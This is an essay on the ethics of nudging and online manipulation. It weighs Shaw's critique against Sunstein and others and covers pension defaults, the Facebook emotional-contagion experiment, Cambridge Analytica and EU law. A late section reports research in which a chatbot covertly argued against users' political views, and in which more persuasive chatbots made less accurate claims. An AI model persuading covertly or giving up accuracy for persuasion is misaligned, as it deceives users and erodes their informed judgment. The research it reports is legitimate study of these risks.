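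Sunstein also denies that nudges are generally covert. A label or a reminder has no effect unless people see it. He concedes that cafeteria customers may see the fruit at the front without realizing that someone put it there to change what they eat. He cites several experiments suggesting that telling people about a default does not weaken its effect.

In one of them, *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues had people complete a hypothetical advance directive, which sets out the treatments someone wants if she becomes too ill to say. The form had one option already selected. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose and others afterwards, with a chance to revise, and the default still influenced both groups. In a laboratory experiment by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues, a default amount raised contributions to cutting carbon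 emissions, and explaining the default's likely influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference.

These experiments show that defaults do not depend on secrecy, which is a real answer to Shaw. But they do not show that people thought the matter over once they knew about the default, because the results would look the same whether people approved of it or just did not bother to change it.

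Labels and reminders are easier to defend, because they give people information to consider. Sunstein's examples include calorie counts, allergy warnings and a message about a doctor's appointment on Thursday. Reminding a patient of an appointment she made does not manipulate her. Shaw's premise about nonrational influence does not cover such cases.

Still, true information can mislead, as Waldron pointed out in a 2014 essay on Sunstein for The New York Review of Books. American officials say that alcohol is responsible for 31 percent of traffic deaths. They don't mention that there is roughly one death for every 11,000 episodes of drunk driving, based on the about 112 million episodes adults reported a year and the 10,228 people killed in crashes involving drunk drivers in 2010. The 31 percent figure frightens people, but a driver can learn almost nothing from it about the danger of a particular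 trip. Waldron doesn't attribute this practice to Sunstein. But the example shows that a label helps people deliberate only if its facts are relevant to their decision, and an official who chose those facts for their effect might find the publicity rule uncomfortable.

Defenders also point to public opinion. Sunstein and Lucia Reisch surveyed people in six European countries and found majority support for most of the nudges they described. This is useful evidence against the idea that nudging insults the public, since many people evidently do not feel insulted, but it cannot replace individual consent. If 70 percent of workers approve of a default, the other 30 percent have not agreed to anything, and even the 70 percent were only judging a policy in a questionnaire.

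### Sunstein's definition of manipulation

Whether a nudge manipulates people depends partly on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* says the disagreement is nowhere more apparent than in discussions of nudges. Sunstein has changed his definition. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), he counted an action as manipulative if it fails to "sufficiently engage" people's ability to think a choice through. A pension default hardly engages that ability, so whether it counted as manipulative depended on what "sufficiently" meant.

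In the 2025 book, Sunstein puts more weight on trickery. He writes that manipulation is often a kind of trickery that treats people "as tools or fools." According to the book's *Epilogue*, the worst cases involve hidden influences that compromise people's ability to make reflective and deliberative choices. He does not think any single definition covers everything, and he separates the question of what manipulation is from whether it is wrong. A doctor who manipulates a patient to save the patient's life is still manipulating, though Sunstein thinks the doctor may be right to do it.

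On this account, the clearest offenders are hidden terms and automatic enrollment in programs that take people's money and time. *Manipulation* compares both to theft in its chapter on legal rights. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, Sunstein also condemns "easy in, hard out" designs, which make canceling much harder than signing up. A clean-energy default would seem acceptable if a city announced it openly and made it simple to switch to something cheaper. Frightening pictures on cigarette packs are harder to classify. They hide nothing, but they work by alarming people, and Sunstein has acknowledged that graphic warnings might count as manipulation.

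Shaw and Sunstein are closer here than her essay suggests. She presented him as holding that an influence isn't manipulative so long as people can choose differently, but by 2025 he asks for more. In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* he looks for legitimate ends, full transparency and public scrutiny, and says that a well-motivated nudge can still undermine autonomy and dignity. In *Evaluating Manipulation* he objects to manipulation on the Kantian ground that it deprives people of agency, and also because outsiders usually know less about a person's life than she does. The remaining dispute is over how many ordinary nudges manipulate people. Sunstein thinks that most don't, and the trickery test supports him on labels and openly announced defaults.

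### Levy's argument that nudges give reasons

In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy rejects the assumption, shared by most critics and defenders, that nudges bypass reasoning. He argues that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to a mental mechanism whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. If he is right, refusing to nudge can threaten autonomy, because it withholds good reasons from people who would have responded to them.

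A new worker may know little about pensions, but her employer has presumably thought about them, so the default gives her some evidence of what a sensible person in her position would do. Sunstein cites experiments by Craig McKenzie and colleagues suggesting that people do interpret defaults as recommendations. She may accept the default without reflection, but people often accept good advice from colleagues in the same way, and nobody thinks that such advice bypasses their reason.

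Levy's argument is awkward for Shaw because she argues, against Kahneman, that deliberation depends on intuition throughout and that the mind does not divide neatly into two systems. She therefore cannot condemn a nudge just because it works quickly and automatically. In The New York Review of Books she proposes dropping the two-systems distinction and focusing instead on "what can and cannot be rationally justified." Whether this answers Levy depends on what has to be justified.

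Shaw's proposal fails if it requires only that people be able to justify the outcome. Most workers can justify saving for retirement, so a default that gets them to save would pass, but so would a subliminal message with the same effect. Shaw must mean that the person has to be able to cite the influence itself as a reason. A worker could say, "My employer recommends this plan, and I trust my employer on pensions," but "I never got around to opting out" would not be a reason for her to think that the plan suits her.

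This version is more promising, and it makes Shaw's objection partly empirical. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new workers in its retirement plan in 1998, with contributions of 3 percent of pay. Most of those workers stayed at 3 percent, a rate that few had chosen when they had to sign up themselves. Some would probably have saved more without the default. Inertia explains well why workers kept the default rate, but so does misplaced trust in the employer, and Levy can point out that ordinary bad advice also misleads people. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could tell workers that the company had picked the rate at random. Those who had relied on it as advice would then have a reason to reconsider, while those who stayed out of inertia would probably still stay.

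Shaw's appeal to justification therefore lets her keep her objection to influences that nobody could accept as reasons once they knew of them. But it doesn't support the general premise that behavioral techniques are nonrational, because the same default can be advice to one worker and a trap for another.

### Enoch on autonomy and Schmidt on democratic control

David Enoch argues in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024) that something may be missing even when a nudge involves no trickery and leads someone to what she really wants. He separates two things that people value as autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's life, and nonalienation is living by one's deepest commitments. A nudge need not damage either. A worker nudged into saving, for example, can still opt out, and she ends up with the savings she cares about.

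According to Enoch, a nudge can break the connection between a person's commitments and her life. Ideally her life fits her commitments because she had the final say and used it, but under a pension default it fits them because somebody else arranged the form well. This is like copying the right answer from a reliable neighbor instead of working it out. Enoch's account explains what is wrong with a benign and fully disclosed nudge, which Shaw's did not. It also suggests that the wrong is often small, since few people regard their pension form as an important expression of who they are.

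Critics fear that if governments may nudge, some people will be able to impose their will on others, a relation Andreas Schmidt calls alien control. In *The Power to Nudge* (2017), he replies that governments can avoid this if they nudge transparently and citizens control the policy democratically. He adds that companies already nudge people in ways that nobody outside the company controls, and that public nudges can limit what those companies do. Someone who cares about alien control may therefore have reason to want more public nudging.

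Shaw could accept much of this, because she wants better regulation of behavioral techniques. But she worries that nudging might damage the control Schmidt relies on. Citizens can supervise a nudge only if they can think critically about it, and she believes a society full of hidden influences makes this harder. The problem is serious when officials nudge people's political opinions, including their opinions about nudging. It is hard to see how it arises for pensions, because workers who were slow to opt out of a savings plan can still vote against the politicians who required it.

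### Waldron's wish to be a better chooser

Among Sunstein's critics, Waldron comes closest to Shaw. He accepts that nudging is a mild kind of paternalism and finds many of Sunstein's proposals sensible individually, but he objects that nudging leaves people's bad habits of choice unchanged. A default can give a worker a good retirement outcome without teaching him to think about retirement. Waldron says that in this way "my choosing is being made a mere means to my ends by somebody else."

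Waldron also finds nudging condescending. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the phrase "Government House utilitarianism" for a morality in which a colonial elite knows the moral truth and gives the natives simpler rules to follow. Waldron sees a trace of this in nudging, because it divides people into those who understand choice and those whose choices need arranging. He would rather have help becoming a better chooser, which is very close to what Shaw hopes public education can do.

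Sunstein's main reply is that nudges preserve choice and that many of them educate. This doesn't fully answer Waldron, whose example, the pension default, teaches nothing. A better reply, also in *Misconceptions about nudges*, is that people have limited time and attention and exercise their agency partly by relying on defaults. Someone who doesn't have to study pension plans can spend the evening thinking about whether to change careers. If people use the time this way, defaults might leave them reasoning more about things that matter to them, which is the opposite of Shaw's fear that nudging wears down critical thought. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

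Education has practical problems too. Waldron quotes Thaler and Sunstein's observation that employees often leave retirement seminars excited about saving more and then fail to follow through. Sunstein sees education as a complement to nudging, which seems right for pensions. But Waldron is worried about what he calls nudge-world, where choice architects and salesmen together manage nearly every decision, and defending defaults one at a time doesn't address that worry.

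### How much nudges change behavior

The size of the effect is disputed, though both sides often write as if nudges were powerful. *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants. It found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is fairly large for such inexpensive interventions, but also signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Later that year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. Their corrected average was 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. They added that effects varied a great deal, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does nothing.

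Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided most of the problem of publication bias in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining the full records of two American nudge units. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, nudges increased the targeted behavior by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Hardly any of the nudge units' trials changed a default, so the smaller figure mostly measures the effect of letters, reminders and simpler forms.

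These results make most nudges look less threatening to autonomy, but also less effective as policy. A reminder letter that changes what one or two people in a hundred do leaves the rest doing what they would have done anyway. Defaults remain the important case because they can change what a large share of people do, and they also give people less to think about than other nudges do.

### Testing a pension default

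A company might put 3 percent of each new worker's pay into a retirement account, which is $1,200 a year for someone earning $40,000. It could announce the policy in a one-page letter, explain that it hopes to overcome procrastination, and let workers opt out by ticking a box.

The company passes Sunstein's test because it has tricked nobody, and it meets the publicity rule by stating its purpose in the letter. Shaw's objections about hidden influence and shaped preferences have little force here, since the influence is open and most workers already wanted some money for old age. Where a law requires the default, as it now does for most new 401(k) plans, citizens have the kind of democratic control over it that Schmidt wants. They don't have that control when an employer adopts the default on its own.

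Shaw's objection to nonrational influence still applies to the workers who stay in the plan only through inertia, and the company cannot identify them from the letter. Some of them may be worse off for staying. Suppose the worker owes $5,000 on a credit card at 20 percent interest. Putting the $1,200 toward that debt would save her about $240 in interest over the next year. If the company adds 50 cents for every dollar she contributes, she gains $600 and should probably stay in the plan. If it adds nothing, she should probably leave, but the default makes her more likely to stay.

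Such cases are common enough to show up in the data. John Beshears and colleagues, in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (2024), studied the staggered introduction of automatic enrollment among small British employers. Each month of enrollment added £32 to £38 to the average worker's pension savings and about £7 to unsecured debt such as overdrafts and personal loans. Most of the saving was therefore real, but some workers were in effect borrowing to fund it. This finding and the American estimate that automatic enrollment raises long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income weaken the argument that the benefits are large enough to settle the matter.

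The default would fail Sunstein's test as well as Shaw's if the company buried the policy in a contract, required a phone call to leave, or chose a fund with high fees because a subsidiary managed it. If the company instead asked every new worker for a yes or a no, it would not rely on inertia. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Gabriel Carroll and colleagues studied a company that did this and found that enrollment was 28 percentage points higher than when workers had to sign up on their own. An employer with a simple plan and workers who have time to read about it can therefore get much of the benefit of a default while leaving the decision to the workers.

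## Online persuasion, consent and democracy, 2017 to 2026

Sunstein and Thaler's condition that nudges leave people better off by their own judgment does little to protect the customers of a company that sells goods or advertising. Such a company does not promise to act for its customers' good, whereas an employer who enrolls workers in a pension plan can claim to act for theirs. In the same 2017 essay for The New York Review of Books, Shaw called the manipulation of preferences "fundamental to the digital economy," though her evidence is uneven.

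### Kahneman's classes and Amazon's nudges

Shaw writes that Kahneman taught a class called "Thinking About Thinking" to technology founders in 2007 and again in 2008, but she merges two events. According to Edge (2008), the foundation that organized both, Kahneman taught the 2007 class alone, and Thaler led the 2008 class, on behavioral economics. Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Elon Musk and Sean Parker took part in 2008. Shaw also names Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Jimmy Wales, but they are not on that year's list.

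The transcript supports her worry better than her own summary does. In *Master Class 2008*, Kahneman (2008) told Musk that people can resist a prime they notice, but that if they don't, "there is no way you can resist it." Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, asked whether such influences were very small overall, and Kahneman later remarked that effects "small at the margin" can change election results. He was therefore recommending this research while describing the danger Shaw saw in it, although most of the priming studies he relied on have since failed to replicate. The transcript doesn't show what the founders did with the lesson. They also heard Thaler propose that companies be made to publish their required disclosures in machine-readable form, which would help customers compare products for themselves.

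Shaw mistakes Amazon's messages to sellers for nudges to its customers. She quotes Bezos telling shareholders that the company generates more than 70 million automated "nudges" in a typical week, and she doubts that these leave Amazon's customers fully free to change direction after reflection. But her quotation omits the rest of the sentence in Amazon's *2014 Annual Report*, where Bezos explains that the nudges alert sellers when they might run out of stock, could add popular products or could lower their prices. Amazon had more than two million outside sellers, so each received roughly 35 nudges a week on average. A seller who learns that she is running out of umbrellas has been given a reason to order more. The letter is not evidence that Amazon steers its shoppers, though it may well do so by other means.

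### The Facebook experiment and consent

Facebook is a better case, because the company did set out to change people's behavior without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 users in one week of January 2012. It tested whether people's own posts would become more or less cheerful when Facebook changed the emotional content of what they saw.

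Software classified a friend's post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. For some users, each positive post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out each time they loaded their News Feed. For others, the same applied to negative posts. Control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

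When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it showed them fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these differences was 0.02 standard deviations, and the smallest was 0.001. Kramer and his coauthors anticipated the objection that the effects were small, noting that on a network of Facebook's size even the smallest would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But the experiment measured only words, and people may match the tone of a conversation without feeling any different.

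Shaw calls this "emotional priming," which is a little misleading because users could see the posts they were reading, unlike the people in Kahneman's example, who cannot see the smiley faces. Users didn't know that Facebook was selecting posts by their emotional content to test the effect.

Facebook argued that users had consented by accepting its terms of service. Shaw reports this defense but does not rebut it, so readers have to reconstruct her reasons for rejecting it from the rest of the essay. If people have only a theoretical freedom to resist an influence they do not know about, they can hardly have agreed to it. Facebook did not ask users to take part, so they could not refuse, and its general terms gave them no reason to expect that it would try to alter their moods.

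The paper's wording helps Shaw here. It states that no researcher saw the text of any post, that the study was "as such" consistent with the Data Use Policy, and that accepting the policy constituted informed consent. This argument about privacy could show that users had agreed to let software count their words, but not that they had agreed to let Facebook rearrange their friends' news to influence them.

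Facebook can reasonably reply that friends post more than anyone can read, so it has to select posts somehow, much as the cafeteria director has to put some food first. Users surely don't need to approve every change to the selection. *All the world's a laboratory*, an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that the psychologist Tal Yarkoni made a similar point. He thought it overblown to speak of manipulation when the effect was so small, and noted that platforms make changes like this all the time without users' knowledge or consent. But although a small effect means the harm is small, users still did not consent, and a practice isn't acceptable just because it is common.

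The journal that published the study took a position between the two. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), its editor, Inder Verma, explained that US rules on human research did not bind Facebook as a private company, and that Cornell University's review board had decided the project did not fall under its program. But he worried that Facebook's practices had not been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

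### Cambridge Analytica and dual-use psychology

In 2017 Shaw was wary of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed to have personality profiles of every adult in America. Such psychographic profiling infers traits such as neuroticism from data about people, so that a campaign can send anxious voters a different message from confident ones. Shaw reminded readers that Nix was making a sales pitch. She noticed that he went from citing hundreds of thousands of completed questionnaires to claiming data on the whole adult population, and wrote that either this was an empty boast or there was "a disturbing story to be told" about where the data came from.

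In March 2018, Shaw discussed the Cambridge Analytica case in *The New Military-Industrial Complex of Big Data Psy-Ops*, for The New York Review of Books. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had built an app that gave Facebook users a personality test, supposedly for academic research. His company had a contract with SCL, Cambridge Analytica's British partner. According to Christopher Wylie, a former employee, the app collected data on the users who took the test and also on their friends, who had not agreed to anything. Even if accepting terms of service counts as consent, users cannot consent for their friends.

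In this essay Shaw argues more broadly that "dual-use" research, which serves both military and civilian purposes, has shaped American social psychology since the Second World War. During the cold war, she says, the military and the CIA funded much of the classic work on conformity, obedience and personality. She grants that dual-use research has produced great benefits in medicine, and says the National Cancer Institute grew partly out of research on biological weapons. But she thinks psychology is different, because a science devoted to changing behavior is "bound to" treat people as "manipulable subjects rather than rational agents."

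"Bound to" is too strong. A drug company can study how patients forget their pills without thinking that patients cannot reason, and a teacher who wants to correct a bias needs the research that found it. Shaw's own hope that behavioral science might improve public education depends on this. It is more plausible that if most of the money for a field comes from people who want to change behavior, researchers will learn more about how to influence people than about how to help them think. Confirming that would take a study of funding and results.

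One of Nix's examples also complicates Shaw's contrast between reasoning and manipulation. He said the owner of a private beach could put up a sign saying that the public beach ends there, or a more effective one warning of sharks. A swimmer who believes the shark warning and stays out of the water is acting rationally, and the problem is that the warning is false. Much of the political persuasion that people call psychological manipulation may be ordinary lying, which works because its targets respond to reasons.

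Shaw ends by calling on governments and the public to watch the private companies that move between military and civilian work. She argues that academics should refuse to treat social problems from the standpoint of propaganda research. Social media companies should protect data much better, and people might in time stop tolerating businesses that depend on exploiting it. Politicians should spend less effort on learning about voters and more on telling voters what they plan to do.

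### Private control of public information

In "Beware the Big Five" (*The New York Review of Books*, April 2018), Shaw turned from techniques of persuasion to the companies that own the channels. The essay reviewed *The Darkening Web*, in which Alexander Klimburg warned that information warfare threatens democracies because they depend on trust. Klimburg worried mostly about governments and regarded the technology companies as independent businesses. Shaw disputed their independence because the state had paid for much of what they sell. One federal program for small firms, funded almost entirely by national security agencies, was investing $2.5 billion a year. Google Earth began at a company backed by the CIA's venture capital fund.

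The government helped to build these companies but has little control over them. Shaw notes that Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook, and Page and Brin at Google, kept more than half the votes in their publicly traded companies. She concludes that the public relies on "the goodwill of a handful of billionaires" for information it can trust. She also cites Facebook's figures that 11.4 million Americans saw advertisements bought by Russians to influence the 2016 election, and that free posts by Russian-backed groups reached 126 million people. These figures do not show whether the material changed anyone's vote.

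Shaw makes an argument about democratic legitimacy across these essays but does not state it in full in any of them. It seems to start from the liberal view that a government's right to rule rests partly on citizens' free and informed judgment. Citizens can judge freely only if they can examine the claims and arguments that reach them. A few companies now decide much of what reaches citizens and sell others the means to influence them, and citizens can neither question the companies' owners effectively nor vote them out. People who answer to nobody therefore have power over something that legitimate government requires. Private companies would then hold a power over belief much like the one she attributes to the state in her book on Nietzsche.

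Newspaper owners have always had some of this power, and few people think that governments elected in the age of the press barons were illegitimate. Shaw could answer that a newspaper prints the same front page for everyone, so its rivals can attack it, whereas a message that a platform shows only to selected people is much harder to answer in public. On this view, the problem is secrecy and concentration. A government could in principle require platforms to publish every political advertisement and disclose whom it targeted.

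Three years later, Shaw was less patient in *Flacking for Facebook*, a piece in The New York Review of Books about Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who became Facebook's chief public defender. Clegg said that platforms hold up a mirror to society. Shaw replied that Facebook's algorithms determine what people see in the mirror, and cited an admission in an internal memo from 2018 that the algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." She also returned to consent, writing that "terms of service are not a bill of rights." A company can write and change its own terms, and its users cannot vote on them.

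Shaw's best example is Facebook's response when Australian legislators proposed making platforms pay for news. Facebook removed news from its service in Australia, along with some pages offering health information and help for victims of domestic violence, and restored them after the government made concessions. It is clear without any psychological theory of unconscious bias that Facebook was exercising power over public information, and that Australians had no vote on how it used that power.

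Shaw's remedy also became tougher. In 2018 she hoped for a "lower tolerance" of business models based on personal data. In 2021 she wrote that if Facebook cannot adapt its model so that it doesn't undermine liberal democracy, legislators must insist that the model has no place in one. She also asserted that the platform "demonstrably has the power to swing elections" without showing that it does, although in 2017 she had said that claims of this kind were impossible to test.

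Shaw's emphasis changes again in her 2022 review of Max Fisher's *The Chaos Machine*, a book about the harm social media does. In the review, reprinted in Business Standard as *The science of the Nudge*, she calls Fisher's account "authoritative and devastating." But in the passage excerpted on Book Marks' page *The Chaos Machine*, she denies that human judgment is reducible to drives that others can manipulate. She wants to know what protects the many people who use social media constantly and do not become extremists, and expects the answer to include education and better public information. This develops the short proposal at the end of her 2017 essay and fits her doubts about Kahneman better than a claim that Facebook can swing elections does.

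### Doubtful science and feared power

Shaw argues that psychologists have not found "the secret key to mind control," that their model of the mind is confused and that many of their experiments will not replicate. She also warns that companies using this psychology endanger democracy. These claims are in tension throughout her case, because if the techniques mostly fail, it is not obvious why anyone should fear them.

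Shaw wrote in 2017 that nobody could test Cambridge Analytica's claims, because an election has no control group. But she argued that democracy is still under threat when unconscious manipulation starts to replace information that people can examine critically. On this view, the harm is that campaigns inform voters less, whether or not the manipulation works. For example, a candidate who spends her money on finding voters' fears has less left for explaining her tax policy.

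This is a fair answer, but it proves less than Shaw needs. Someone who offers an official a bribe does wrong even if the official refuses it, but the official's decision is still sound. Similarly, a campaign that tries and fails to manipulate voters has treated them with contempt, but it hasn't made the election result illegitimate. To challenge the result, one would have to show that the manipulation worked on many people. It would also help to know whether campaigns give voters fewer arguments than they used to, but Shaw cites no evidence that they do.

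The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated Cambridge Analytica for three years and reported its findings in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020). According to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*, the regulator thought that the company had oversold its powers and may have exaggerated its claim to hold over 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans. The company mostly used methods that were routine at other firms. Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica ‘not involved’ in EU referendum, finds ICO* adds that the regulator found no significant involvement by the company in the Brexit vote.

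Some newspapers took this as an acquittal. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the letter was limited in scope, that informed critics had never alleged a link to the Leave campaigns, and that the company had still used Facebook users' data without adequate consent. Both readings can be right, because the findings undercut the idea that the company had a secret weapon but do not answer the complaint about consent. The finding that its methods were ordinary even slightly weakens the case of Shaw's opponents, because it means the methods did not disappear when the company shut down in 2018.

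Experiments on psychographic targeting have also produced modest results. The best-known success comes from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues. They matched advertisements to people's likely personalities and reported up to 40 percent more clicks and 50 percent more purchases. But the purchase figure comes from an experiment in which the advertisements reached about 3.1 million people, of whom 390 bought something. Dean Eckles and colleagues pointed out that Facebook's software selects which members of an audience see an advertisement, so the people who saw matching and mismatching versions may have differed to begin with.

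Political targeting looks no stronger. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, found that choosing messages to suit the audience could be at least 70 percent more persuasive than sending everyone the same one, though mainly on one of the two policies they tested. Using more than one fact about each person brought no further gain. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) found that messages the language model GPT-4 tailored to individual readers were no more persuasive than its untailored ones. Cambridge Analytica's thousands of facts about each voter were probably the least valuable part of what it sold. Shaw noted in 2017 that Kogan, who was then using the surname Spectre, had himself told people the profiles were too inaccurate to be useful for individuals.

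### Persuasion by AI

Newer evidence is far less reassuring about persuasion in general. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These findings undercut the argument that machine persuasion is no threat because the techniques don't work.

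Effective persuasion, however, does not look much like the hidden influence Shaw described. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved opinion by 21 points. Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, while the open one could argue from the start. But any chatbot that has to hide its attempts to persuade may face that limit.

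The list of writings on Shaw's website includes no title on AI safety, and it would be wrong to assign her a view of these experiments. Her argument still applies to them. She objects to influence that avoids reasons, and a chatbot that openly argues its case is giving reasons. If its arguments are good, a 21-point change might be an example of democratic deliberation going well.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found in experiments with nearly 77,000 people that chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Tailoring the message to the person mattered much less. But the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their statements less accurate. A voter can reason well from false information, and she can seldom check twenty claims during a conversation. This evidence weakens Shaw's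 account of how people are steered but strengthens her concern about who controls public information, since a company that trains a chatbot can decide how much accuracy to give up for persuasion.

### Hidden influence and European law

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum explain more exactly what is wrong with manipulation, which they define as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. They argue that digital technology makes manipulation easier because companies can learn each person's weaknesses from her data and change what she sees without her noticing. They share Shaw's concern for autonomy, but they consider secrecy essential to manipulation, whereas Shaw stresses that it avoids appealing to reasons.

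The two accounts can disagree. Susser and his coauthors would not count a frightening political advertisement as manipulation if it named its sponsor, because it would hide nothing, though Shaw might well object to it. By contrast, the covert chatbot gave people arguments, which is what Shaw asks for, but hid its purpose of changing their minds. Susser and his coauthors can explain directly why that is troubling, at least if the chatbot took advantage of users who trusted it to be neutral. Shaw would have to say that being able to assess an argument includes knowing the speaker's purpose, which seems true and would improve her account.

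The European Union's AI Act takes up some of the same ideas. Since February 2, 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to decide differently, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

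These conditions exclude much of what worries Shaw. She thinks that manipulation damages politics even when nobody can prove its effects, while the Act requires harm that is likely and significant. A chatbot that covertly shifted opinion on an economic policy by one point would probably fall outside the ban, although a regulator might argue that a small shift across a whole electorate is significant.

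Another EU regulation comes closer to the remedies she proposed in 2018. Since October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target political advertising online must have collected it from the person concerned, with that person's explicit, separate consent. Accepting a platform's general terms is not enough, and data taken from a user's friends would not qualify. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Meta called the requirements unworkable. European voters had no say in that decision, just as Australians had none when Facebook removed their news.
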